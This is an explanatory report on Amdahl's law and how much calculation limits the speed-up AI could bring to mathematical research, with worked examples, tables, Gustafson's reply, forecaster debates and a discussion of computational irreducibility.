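# Amdahl's law and the computational share of mathematical research

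## Amdahl's law and the two kinds of work in mathematics

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. The part that stays slow limits the overall gain, however fast the rest becomes. Gene Amdahl of IBM made the argument behind the law in 1967, about computers with many processors. People who forecast AI progress now use it too, because AI systems speed up some parts of research much more than others.

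Mathematics also has parts of this kind. Suppose a proof takes a year of thought and then a month of machine time to get through a long list of cases that only a computer can handle. If an AI system does the thinking in an afternoon, the month of machine time remains, so the project takes a month and an afternoon instead of thirteen months. Faster thinking can make this project at most thirteen times as fast. Whether mathematics as a whole resembles it depends on how much of the work is calculation, and on whether the amount of calculation stays the same as the thinking speeds up.

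By late 2026 AI systems were settling major open problems in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI announced in September that its AI agents had resolved a variant of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and said he had found the proof with the company's model Claude, the same article reports. A day later two organisations that work on proof-checking software certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

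### Deriving the limit

Let T be the time a job takes today. A share s of that time goes on work that cannot get faster, and the rest, 1 − s, goes on work that becomes A times faster. The new time is the unchanged part plus the sped-up part:

new time = s·T + (1 − s)·T / A

Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/A)

As A grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and S rises towards its upper limit, 1/s. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) also calculates each part's new time by dividing its original time by its speed-up, and extends the formula to a job with any number of parts, each with its own share of the original time and its own speed-up. Amdahl's law is the case with two parts, one of which has a speed-up of 1.

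With s at 5% and A at 100, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595, and the job runs 16.8 times faster. Raising A to 1,000 increases the speedup only to 19.6, and no value of A takes it past 20. The speedup reaches 10, half its limit, at A = 19, where the fast and slow parts take equally long. At A = 100 the slow part takes up 84% of the running time, so speeding up the fast part further has little effect.

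| Share of time that stays slow (s) | A = 10 | A = 100 | A = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small shares of slow work matter only when A is large. At A = 10 it makes little difference whether 1% or 5% of the time stays slow, but at A = 1,000 the overall speedups differ more than fourfold.

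Amdahl argued from measurements, not from this algebra, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, the paper that gave the law its name. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", the work of moving and organising data, and that fraction had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a machine built for one purpose might halve the fraction but would very probably not cut it to a third, and he put the upper limit on speed at five to seven times that of a sequential machine.

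The modern formula gives much the same numbers, with a ceiling of 5 for a share of 20% and about 7.5 for a share of 13%. So Amdahl's limit already allowed for some shrinking of the slow part, and it was only as good as his judgement of how far that part could shrink.

### Thinking and calculating

To apply the law to mathematics, this report divides the work into thinking and calculating. Thinking means choosing a problem, finding an idea and writing an argument that others can follow. Calculating means running a procedure with fixed rules, such as going through a list of cases, searching for an object with a required property, or testing a statement about numbers up to some bound. The computational share is the fraction of the work that is calculating. In the example above, the month of calculating is one thirteenth of the project, so the computational share, measured in time, is 7.7%.

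Either kind of work, calculating or thinking, can settle whether the whole numbers from 1 to 5 can be split into two groups so that neither group contains two numbers, possibly equal, together with their sum. The answer is no. To show this by calculating, we can list all 32 ways of sorting the five numbers into two groups and find a forbidden sum in each. The proof by thinking takes a few lines. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the numbers 1 and 2 must be in different groups, and since 2 + 2 = 4, so must 2 and 4. That puts 4 with 1. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must go in the other group, with 2. Then 5 cannot go in either group, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5.

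With three groups, the first range that fails is 1 to 14, which has about 4.8 million possible sortings. Each further number triples the count. Mathematicians often approach such questions with a SAT solver (short for "satisfiability"), a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They translate each statement like "7 is in the first group" into a yes-or-no variable and each forbidden sum into a condition, and the solver searches for a combination that meets every condition. It uses logic to rule out whole blocks of cases at a time, so it can handle lists too long for any computer to check one by one, though a hard instance can still run for a very long time.

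Lean is a different kind of tool, a programming language and proof assistant in which the author writes a proof as code and a computer checks every step. Alpöge published his proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines, Mint reported. Hindustan Times explained that the software confirms that an argument proves the claim written at the top of the file, but cannot confirm that this claim matches the famous problem, so people still have to compare the two. Checking a finished proof also takes machine time, which is separate from the time spent on calculations to find the proof.

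An AI system's thinking also runs on computers, but it still counts as thinking here. The processor time a language model uses while looking for an idea belongs to the part that A speeds up. Calculating means the searches and case checks that a human mathematician with the same argument would also have had to run.

### What the law takes for granted

The formula assumes that the job is fixed, that its parts run one after another, and that the slow share does not shrink. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design, lists identical processors and a fixed split between serial and parallel work among the law's premises, and concludes that modern hardware no longer fits them. Mathematics may not fit the formula's assumptions either, and later sections test each one.

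A mathematician with faster tools may choose a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. John Gustafson raised the same objection for computers in 1988. The two kinds of work can also overlap, since the month-long computation could run while its author works on another chapter of the proof. With complete overlap, the project takes twelve months before the thinking is sped up and one month afterward, so the maximum speed-up falls only from 13 to 12. Thinking twelve times faster is enough to reach that maximum.

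Shrinking the slow share has a much larger effect. If a cleverer argument cuts the month of machine time to three days, the ceiling on that project's speedup rises from 13 to about 130. The puzzle with five numbers is a small example, since a few deductions replaced 32 checks. Amdahl wrote that engineers found it hard to foresee how they would get past the next bottleneck, yet "the successive obstacles have been hurdled".

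### Why AI forecasters argue about it

Much of the recent interest in Amdahl's law comes from people trying to estimate how fast AI could improve itself. If AI systems take over most AI research, progress might accelerate enormously, or it might stall on the tasks they cannot do faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the second possibility in economic terms: rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while essential slow tasks remain, because the slow tasks make up a growing share of the real cost of research and eventually set its pace.

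Some direct evidence of this comes from inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Human review of this code then became a new bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a signature of Amdahl's law. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, makes a related point about experiments, without naming the law, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He explains that some computations must wait for earlier ones, so more computing power allows more experiments at once without shortening any single one.

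The sharpest dispute concerned AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI research automating itself. In its *Takeoff Forecast*, research progresses 25 times faster once AI can do the job of the best human researcher, 250 times faster at a "superintelligent" level of research, and 2,000 times faster at the last milestone. Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that speed-ups of this size are possible only if nearly every detail of research can accelerate. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, at most 0.05% of the work can stay slow, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. In the comments, one reader imagined research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI gives no real help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow and progress can be at most 100 times faster.

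The forecast had already addressed this objection. The passage that Newman quotes describes an AI that is poor at carrying out experiments but far better than people at choosing them. Carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, yet overall progress could still more than double because the experiments are better. In Amdahl's terms, the job has changed because the same finding now needs fewer experiments. Newman accepted that this could happen for two factors but doubted that it would work across a long and varied list of activities.

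Ryan Greenblatt, one of the main respondents, objected on different grounds. He read each milestone as a statement about the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that has reached it has no weak activity left to hold it back. In his follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman agreed that he had misread the milestones and withdrew the claim that the law would limit progress after each one. He still doubted whether such speed-ups are possible while the supply of computing power, data and human experts stays roughly constant.

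The underlying disagreement is whether the law is only algebra or also a claim about the world. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the same formula for the human effort left over when people work with AI. It calls the law "ultimately just algebra", though algebra that changed how engineers designed processors for decades. On this view the law holds for any value of s, including zero. A participant in the discussion of Newman's post described it as mathematics joined to "long experience of how complex systems tend to decompose in practice". This implies that any complicated job will turn out to have a slow part when examined closely.

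Another commenter had shown how little the algebra alone settles. Suppose 199 activities take humans a year each and one takes a hundred years. An AI that is half as good as people at the easy ones and a hundred times better at the hard one could finish in two years if all the activities ran in parallel. If they had to be done one after another, the easy ones alone would take the AI 398 years. The reply was that human research does not depend on one long serial task. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how research is organised, which the formula does not address. Experience with computers and companies is a good reason to look for a slow part, but it does not show how large that part is in a field where nobody has measured it.

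Pure mathematics came up in the same discussion as the case with no slow part. A commenter imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed, and expected progress to be more than a thousand times faster. The commenter assumed, for simplicity, that computing power doesn't help pure mathematics. If instead calculation takes 5% of the time on a typical project and cannot be shortened, the copies finish such a project at most 20 times sooner, although with enough machines they could work on a vast number of projects at once.

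## What the computational share is a share of

The limit of 20 holds when calculation takes 5% of a project's time. Someone who claims that "5% of mathematics is computation" may instead mean 5% of the machine work, now that AI systems also do their thinking on machines, or an average over many projects, most of which need no calculation. The limit of 20 applies to something different in each case, and in some cases adding machines removes it.

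Amdahl's own figure of 40% for housekeeping was a share of the instructions executed, which equals a share of time only if a housekeeping instruction takes as long as any other. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) blames Amdahl's successors for the habit of counting instructions. The fraction in the formula should be the time spent on work that processors cannot share, divided by the total time. With that definition, the law also applies to activities that don't involve computers.

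### The elapsed time of one project

Suppose a mathematician thinks about a problem for 1,900 hours, roughly a working year, and the argument then needs 10,000 core-hours of calculation. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. If the calculation splits perfectly into independent pieces, 100 cores finish it in 100 hours and 100,000 cores finish it in 6 minutes. The same calculation therefore takes 5% of the project's time in the first case and about 0.005% in the second.

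| Cores | Time for the calculation | Share of elapsed time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 hours | 84% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 hours | 5% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1 hour | 0.05% | 1,901 |
| 100,000 | 6 minutes | 0.005% | 19,001 |

If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the mathematician with 100 cores finishes 16.8 times faster and the one with 100,000 cores finishes 99.5 times faster. The second mathematician need not pay more, because cloud companies rent machines by the hour, and a thousand servers for one hour cost no more than one server for a thousand hours.

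Today few people would bother to organise 100,000 cores to save 100 hours out of 2,000. Once the thinking takes 19 hours, those 100 hours are most of the project, and renting more cores becomes clearly worthwhile. So a computational share measured while people think slowly probably overstates how much computation would limit fast thinkers, at least for calculations that split well across cores.

Large searches through cases often do split well among processors. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solved the five-group version of the puzzle about sorting numbers so that no group contains two numbers together with their sum. The numbers from 1 to 160 can be sorted into five such groups, but the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. Proving this took more than 14 years of processor time, but the work sped up in proportion to the number of processors, even with thousands of them, so 2,000 processors would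 need about two and a half days. The method, cube-and-conquer, first splits the problem into millions of smaller ones by fixing some of the yes-or-no variables. Ordinary SAT solvers then work through these independently.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) reports a similar result for the question of whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Solving took about 35,000 hours of processor time and verification another 16,000, and a computing cluster finished both in about two days.

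No real calculation splits perfectly, though. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) applies cube-and-conquer to Ramsey problems, which ask how large a network must be before it has to contain one of two given patterns. The paper evaluates a way of splitting by how long the cutting takes and how long the hardest piece takes to solve, since the calculation cannot finish before that piece does. If one piece of the 10,000 core-hours takes two hours, the project's ceiling is 951, still far above 20, however many cores the mathematician rents. In other calculations each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores barely help. The length of the longest such chain, the sequential depth, then sets the ceiling.

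### Latency and throughput

A project's latency is the time from its start to its finish, and throughput is the number of projects finished per year. More machines shorten a project's latency only if its calculation can be split among them, but they can raise throughput even if it can't, because different projects can run on different machines.

In the earlier example, a project takes a year of thought followed by a month of machine time. A mathematician who owns the machine and works on one project at a time leaves it idle for twelve months out of every thirteen. If an AI system does the thinking in an afternoon, the machine runs almost without a break. The mathematician then finishes about one project a month instead of one every thirteen months, so latency and throughput both improve almost 13-fold.

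If thirteen mathematicians share the machine and stagger their projects so that each needs it in a different month, the machine is always busy and the group finishes one project a month. Instant thinking cuts the latency of each project from thirteen months to one, but the group still finishes one project a month. To finish more, it needs another machine.

So if the calculating machines are busy for a fraction u of the time, faster thinking can raise throughput by at most a factor of 1/u unless someone adds machines. That limit is a factor of 13 for the lone mathematician (u = 1/13) and 1, meaning no gain, for the group (u = 1).

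When computers were scarce, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that a large computer was "too fast and too costly" to think alongside a single person and had to divide its time among many users. Sharing kept the machine from sitting idle, and AI mathematicians with many projects in progress would do the same.

The machines that run the AI systems also cost less per result when they are busy. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites measurements in which a language model cost 2.6 times as much per unit of output when handling 8 requests at once as the same setup did when handling 48. The savings from adding requests shrink as the machines fill up.

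### Machine work when the thinker is also a machine

When people do the thinking, machines do only the calculation. An AI mathematician uses machines for both, so the computational share can also be calculation's share of machine work, measured in chip-hours or money.

Suppose a typical project takes 100 units of machine work, 95 to run the AI system and 5 to calculate. If better software cuts the work of running the AI system by a factor of 100, a project takes 0.95 + 5 = 5.95 units, and the same machines can complete 16.8 times as many projects. Further cuts could never raise this above 20 times, because each project still needs 5 units for calculation. Amdahl's formula applies unchanged, with machine work in place of time.

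Suppose instead that thinking takes as much machine time as before, and the owner buys 100 times as many machines. Output can then grow up to 100-fold, and the limit of 20 does not apply, because there are more machines for calculating as well as for thinking. The two gains multiply, so cutting the machine time for thinking by a factor of 100 and running 100 times as many machines gives up to 1,680 times the output.

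Arguments about AI research often hold the number of chips fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does so because that number is unlikely to grow much over the short periods in question. In its model, software that gets more work from the same chips acts like growth in the number of AI researchers. The model counts only the chips that run these researchers, not any that run their experiments. In the mathematical example, that would mean counting the 95 units and ignoring the 5 that set the limit.

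The figure of 16.8 also assumes that machines no longer needed for thinking can be used equally well for calculation. But language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), while SAT solvers run mostly on ordinary processors (CPUs), so the formula's assumption of identical processors, which *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* rejects for modern hardware, fails here too. If a laboratory's CPUs are already fully used for calculation, cutting the GPU time needed for thinking by a factor of 100 frees many GPUs, but the laboratory completes no more projects. If the laboratory rents its machines, it can spend less on GPUs and more on CPUs. The 5% is then best read as a share of spending, which changes with the price of either kind of chip.

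Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, measured how much the hardware matters by timing five AI agents on two computers. An AI agent here is a system in which a language model calls other programs as tools. Both computers had strong CPUs, but one had a much faster GPU.

- A coding agent wrote programs on the GPU and ran them on the CPU. On the computer with the slower GPU, running the programs took 38% of the time in one set of tests and 25% in another. On the computer with the faster GPU it took up to 65%.
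- An agent that answered mathematics questions with the help of the calculation service WolframAlpha spent about 88% of its time running the language model on the slower GPU and 77% on the faster one.
- A chemistry agent working on large molecules spent 85% of its time in a CPU program on one computer and 88% on the other. The faster GPU made almost no difference to the total.

The chemistry agent had little left to gain from a faster GPU. The coding agent had more to gain, and its computational share rose as the thinking sped up, as Amdahl's law predicts. All these agents used small language models on short tasks, so the percentages can't be applied to research mathematics. They do show that the share depends on the hardware as well as the task.

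Such agents alternate between the two kinds of chip, as *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) also describes, so one chip tends to sit idle while the other works. A machine that serves several agents can fill this idle time with another agent's work. Raj and colleagues built a scheduler that does this, and it finished up to 1.7 times as many tasks in the same time.

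### Faster mathematicians and more of them

Forecasts often multiply the speed of AI researchers by their number. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. By the report's count, this is a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The researchers still expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck.

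In mathematics, the same 900-fold increase can have very different effects. If calculation takes 5% of a project's elapsed time, one mathematician who thinks 30 times faster finishes the project 12.2 times as fast. If 30 such mathematicians divide the thinking perfectly, they finish it 19.6 times as fast, so the other 29 add little. If each takes a different project, every project is still finished 12.2 times as fast, and the group completes 367 times as many projects as one ordinary mathematician. Each then needs a machine, which is busy about 61% of the time.

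Even the 19.6 is optimistic, because thinking can't be divided perfectly among researchers. Trammell points out that two research teams doing the same work make only one discovery, so extra researchers help only if they can take on different tasks and combine the results. Copies of one AI system also tend to share its biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

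Economists often represent this by treating N copies as one thinker who is N to the power λ times faster, with λ below 1. If λ is 0.4, a severe penalty, 100 copies are equivalent to one thinker who is 6.3 times faster. They finish the project with 5% calculation 5 times as fast, while one thinker who is 100 times faster finishes it 16.8 times as fast.

Speed is therefore better than numbers for finishing one particular project. It is also harder to buy. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a company that wants each token sooner can spread the model over more GPUs. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how far this can go. With N GPUs the delay per token is roughly

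delay = a(√N − 1) + b/N

where b is the time a single GPU needs to read the whole model from memory and a reflects the time GPUs spend exchanging partial results. Reading gets faster as the GPUs share it, but the exchanges get slower. The delay is smallest at N = (2b/a)^(2/3), and any further GPUs make the model slower. If b is 50 times a, the best number is about 22 GPUs, and the model runs about 8 times faster than it would on one.

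In this simplified version of Erdil's model, running an AI model at its highest speed costs about three times as much per token as running it at its cheapest speed. Erdil found that the fastest commercial services for two open models from 2024 were already within a factor of two of the maximum speed. A 100-fold gain in thinking speed would therefore have to come mostly from better chips or models that need less computation to reach the same idea. Buying 100 times as many GPUs would mainly let a company run more copies of a model.

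*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* estimates the combined effect of both changes. It compares an ordinary AI company with an imaginary one that has the same computing power but 50 times as many staff, all of them world-class and working 50 times faster. Greater numbers and speed together give the imaginary company 2,500 times the labour, but the post's best guess is that its research would go about 20 times faster. That is a judgement about AI research, where experiments take a great deal of computing. Computing power doesn't limit a mathematician whose problems need no calculation, but the thinking is still hard to divide.

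### The mix of projects

So far every project has been alike. But calculation could also take 5% of a field's time if many projects needed none and a few needed a lot. Suppose a mathematician finishes ten equally long projects a year. Nine are light, meaning they need no calculation, and one is heavy, with half its time spent calculating. Calculation still takes 5% of the year.

With thinking 100 times faster, each of the nine light projects takes a hundredth of its old time. The heavy one still takes 50.5% of its old time, because its calculating half does not speed up. The whole list takes 5.95% of a year, so it finishes 16.8 times sooner, as it would if every project were 5% calculation. The light projects each finish 100 times sooner and the heavy one about twice as soon, so the average of the ten speed-ups is about 90, far more than the speed-up of either the whole list or the heavy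 project.

Infinitely fast thinking would make the list 20 times faster to finish and the heavy project twice as fast, and there would be no limit on the speedup of the light projects. A combinatorialist whose work depends on large searches may therefore notice little change while a colleague in another field works many times faster.

### Gustafson's reply

The mathematician will probably not repeat the same list, and John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law because it assumes that the workload stays fixed. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel computer than on a single processor. Denning explains in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) that a limit of 200 assumes practical programs are at least half a percent sequential.

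Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016, 1,020 and 1,021 on a computer with 1,024 processors. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid flow. Their sequential parts took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson's explanation was that people do not use a faster machine to run the same simulation sooner. They run a more detailed simulation in the same time. The extra detail adds work that processors can share, while the sequential part (loading the program, for instance) stays about the same size. If the sequential part takes a share s′ of the time on the parallel machine, a single processor would need

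s′ + (1 − s′)·N

times as long to do the same work. With s′ at 0.4% and 1,024 processors this gives 1,020. The formula is a straight line in s′ with no ceiling, so the speed-up keeps growing as N grows.

Gustafson measures the share on the parallel machine, after the speed-up, while Amdahl measures it on a single processor, before the speed-up. For the enlarged simulation, 0.4% of the time on the parallel machine corresponds to about 0.0004% of the time on a single processor. With that smaller figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of 1,020. Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misreading them. It remains an empirical question whether people enlarge the job when their tools improve, and which part of it grows when they do.

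In Gustafson's simulations, larger problems added work to the part that could be sped up, but a larger mathematical problem can add work to the part that can't. The five-group version of the number-sorting puzzle took 14 years of processor time, and for six groups Heule could cite only a lower bound of 536 on the answer. A mathematician who thinks faster gains little by attempting the six-group version in the same way.

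A mathematician can still follow Gustafson's approach by switching to problems that need less calculation. The table shows one year's output under several ways of choosing projects, assuming thinking is 100 times faster.

| Choice of projects | Light results | Heavy results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Same mix as before | 151 | 17 | 168 |
| Still one heavy project a year | 949 | 1 | 950 |
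| Light projects only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

By keeping to one heavy project, the mathematician raises total output 95-fold, well above the ceiling of 20. The gain comes entirely from light projects, and calculation still takes about 5% of the year.

Some evidence suggests that tools influence which problems people choose. In 1957 Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting data. He also found that his choice of what to attempt had depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on whether he was intellectually capable of it. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the effect is plausible. If it is general, any computational share measured today partly reflects which calculations mathematicians have found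 convenient, and it will change as thinking takes less effort.

### Whether the easy output is worth as much

Gustafson's reply counts results as if they were interchangeable. Liang takes Gustafson's law to mean that more routine work can be done in the same time, which is "exploitation scaling, not exploration scaling". The same concern applies to the table, where 949 of the 950 results are of the kind that became quick to produce.

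Before the speed-up, a heavy project and a light one took the same time. Afterwards, the heavy one takes as long as 50.5 light ones, so anyone trying to produce as many results as possible will avoid it. Suppose a heavy result is worth 100 light ones. The year's output before the speed-up, nine light results and one heavy one, was then worth 109 light results. With one heavy project and 949 light ones, it is worth about 1,049, less than 10 times as much. Keeping the old mix would have multiplied it by 16.8. The value of each light result may also fall as their number grows, since mathematicians will probably solve the most interesting problems first.

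How far the objection applies to mathematics depends on whether problems that need little calculation are also routine. Liang distinguishes between decisions that an AI system can predict from what it already knows and decisions that it cannot, which is a separate matter from how much calculation a problem needs. The proof that there are infinitely many primes needs no computer, and neither do the proofs of many of the deepest theorems in the subject. A mathematician who moves towards problems that need little calculation may therefore be moving towards the most original work available, or towards minor variations on known theorems.

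Gustafson wrote that nobody runs a problem of fixed size on different numbers of processors "except when doing academic research". Mathematicians do often want the answer to one particular question, and if that question needs a long calculation, proving more results on other questions won't help.

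## When a computation counts as irreducible

Amdahl's ceiling applies to any question that can't be answered without a long calculation, no matter how clever the researcher is. But some calculations are long only because nobody has found a better method, and one good idea could raise the ceiling for those. People call both kinds of calculation "irreducible", and they use the word to make three different claims.

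| Claim | What would establish it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows a shorter route | A review of the methods people have tried | Anyone finding a shorter route |
| No shorter route exists | A proof that covers every method of a stated kind | Nothing, if the proof is right, though a method of another kind may still be shorter |
| The process is irreducible in Wolfram's sense | A proof that no program finds the state after n steps with much less work than running them | One program that does |

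The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea of computational irreducibility in the early 1980s. A process that computes each step from the one before is irreducible if there is no way to work out its state after n steps with much less computation than running it takes. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) observes that Wolfram doesn't seem to take a position on whether no shortcut exists or people merely don't know one. The difference matters for Amdahl's law because the ceiling on speedup is permanent only if no shortcut exists.

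### Rule 30

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about his favourite example, Rule 30. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. When the row starts with a single black cell, the centre column of the resulting pattern looks random.

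One question is whether finding the nth cell in that column takes effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. A fast enough program would show that the answer is no, but proving that it is yes would require ruling out every such program. Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds for particular computations are weak, and amount to saying that a program must at least read its input. For the millionth cell, the input is about 20 binary digits, so the true minimum could be anywhere between about 20 steps and a trillion.

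Rule 150, a close relative, does have a shortcut. In the column next to the centre, the colour of the nth cell depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or odd number of zeros. The digits of π are a less clear-cut case. Until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to do it. His method still takes work at least proportional to n.

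*Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that it is too strict to call a process irreducible only when the one way to know step n is to go through all the steps before it. A program might reach step n through equally many, slightly different steps, which would disqualify the process even though the program saved no work. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Zwirn and Delahaye gave a formal definition that allows for such programs. They proved that if a process meets the definition, no program can find its nth state faster than simulation does. To apply the theorem to rule 30, someone would still have to show that rule 30 meets the definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how people represent a problem.

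### Why a single answer cannot be irreducible

Mathematicians often want one answer, and finding a single answer cannot be irreducible in the ordinary sense, because a program that just prints the answer takes almost no time to run. Heule's calculation for the five-group number-sorting puzzle had a yes-or-no answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" was already correct before he ran it. His calculation took 14 years of processor time to find out which.

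The same trick works for any finite list of questions, since a program can store the answers in a table. No program can store infinitely many answers, so running time measures difficulty only for an infinite family of questions, such as the number-sorting puzzle for every range and every number of groups. Rule 30's centre column also gives an infinite family, with one question for each whole number n.

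Limiting the size of the program also rules out the table. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026) examines all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three internal states and two symbols. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For one function, every machine of this size that computes it takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the input. One of the 4.3 billion machines with four states computes the same function in only 7 steps, even on very long inputs. A different function, also slow with three states, got essentially no faster with four. Wolfram's counts are partly empirical, since one machine stops on every input up to 41 and then runs forever on 42.

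A single provable statement has a definite difficulty if we measure it by the length of its shortest proof in a fixed formal system. But changing the system can change that length enormously, and adding the statement itself as an axiom cuts the proof to one line. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that in resolution, the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, the shortest proof that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole among n holes grows exponentially with n. A person who is allowed to count can prove it in a sentence. A case check that is irreducible for a SAT solver may therefore be easy for a mathematician.

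### A lower bound that covers every program

Computer scientists have proved some lower bounds on running time that apply to all programs. By the time hierarchy theorem, computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. For example, there are families of questions that a program can answer in about n² steps but that no program can answer in about n steps, where n is the length of the question.

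The proof uses programs that examine programs. Some programs, given their own text as input, answer "yes" within n³ steps, where n is the length of the text. We can find out whether a program does this by running it for that long. Suppose a program Q could always find out in about n² steps. We could then write a program D that runs Q on any text and gives the opposite answer. D takes hardly longer than Q, so it finishes within n³ steps if the text is long enough, and we can pad D's own text with blank lines to make it long enough.

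Running D on its own text leads to a contradiction. If D answers "yes", it does so within n³ steps, so Q's answer about D is "yes" and D must answer "no". If D answers "no", Q's answer is "no" and D must answer "yes". So Q can't exist.

Thought cannot remove the calculation from this family of questions, though individual questions in it may be easy. But the family is artificial, and no comparable proof covers the calculations that mathematicians run in practice. For the general problem that SAT solvers work on, nobody has ruled out a method that is fast on every instance. Ruling one out would settle the P versus NP question, on which Wolfram says there has been almost no progress in half a century.

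### Total work and sequential depth

Even if nobody can reduce the number of steps in a calculation, many machines may be able to share them. The total number of steps, called the work, can be far larger than the number that must happen one after another, called the sequential depth. Finding the millionth cell in the center column of rule 30 by running the rule takes about a trillion updates, but all the cells in a row can change at once, so a million processors could finish in about a million rounds.

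Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted a calculation that extra machines could not speed up, so that an encrypted message would stay secret for a chosen time, such as a year. They first considered an ordinary cipher with a key short enough to find by trying every possibility. If a computer tests S keys a second and the message should stay secret for T seconds, the key needs about log₂(2ST) bits. At a million keys a second, a 46-bit key lasts a little over a year on average. But a thousand computers can divide the keys between them and find the right one in about ten hours on average.

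Their solution was repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two large secret primes to get n. The solver squares a number a, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this on each result until it has done t squarings. Repeated squaring is normally a shortcut, since ten squarings turn 3 into 3 to the power 1,024, which would otherwise take 1,023 multiplications. Here the exponent is 2 to the power t, so even with the shortcut the solver needs t squarings, each starting from the result of the one before.

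The sender knows the primes and can skip most of this work. With the small primes 5 and 7, n is 35, and squaring 2 ten times modulo 35 gives 4, 16, 11, 16, 11 and so on, ending at 16. The sender instead multiplies 5 − 1 by 7 − 1 to get 24, then reduces the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, modulo 24 to get 16. The answer is therefore 2^16 modulo 35, which is also 16. With large primes and billions of squarings, this shortcut saves nearly all the work.

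Nobody has proved that a solver without the primes must do all t squarings in order. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that the process "seems" intrinsically sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise it to any large degree. A fast method for factoring n would defeat the puzzle by revealing the primes. Even if the number of squarings is fixed, a faster computer finishes them sooner. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind as the key to a time capsule. By the time of his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, more than one party had solved it and the capsule was open.

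If their conjecture is right, sequential calculations limit a project much more firmly than searches do. If the 10,000 core-hours in the earlier example were one chain instead of separate pieces, the ceiling would stay at 1.2 no matter how many cores the mathematician rented.

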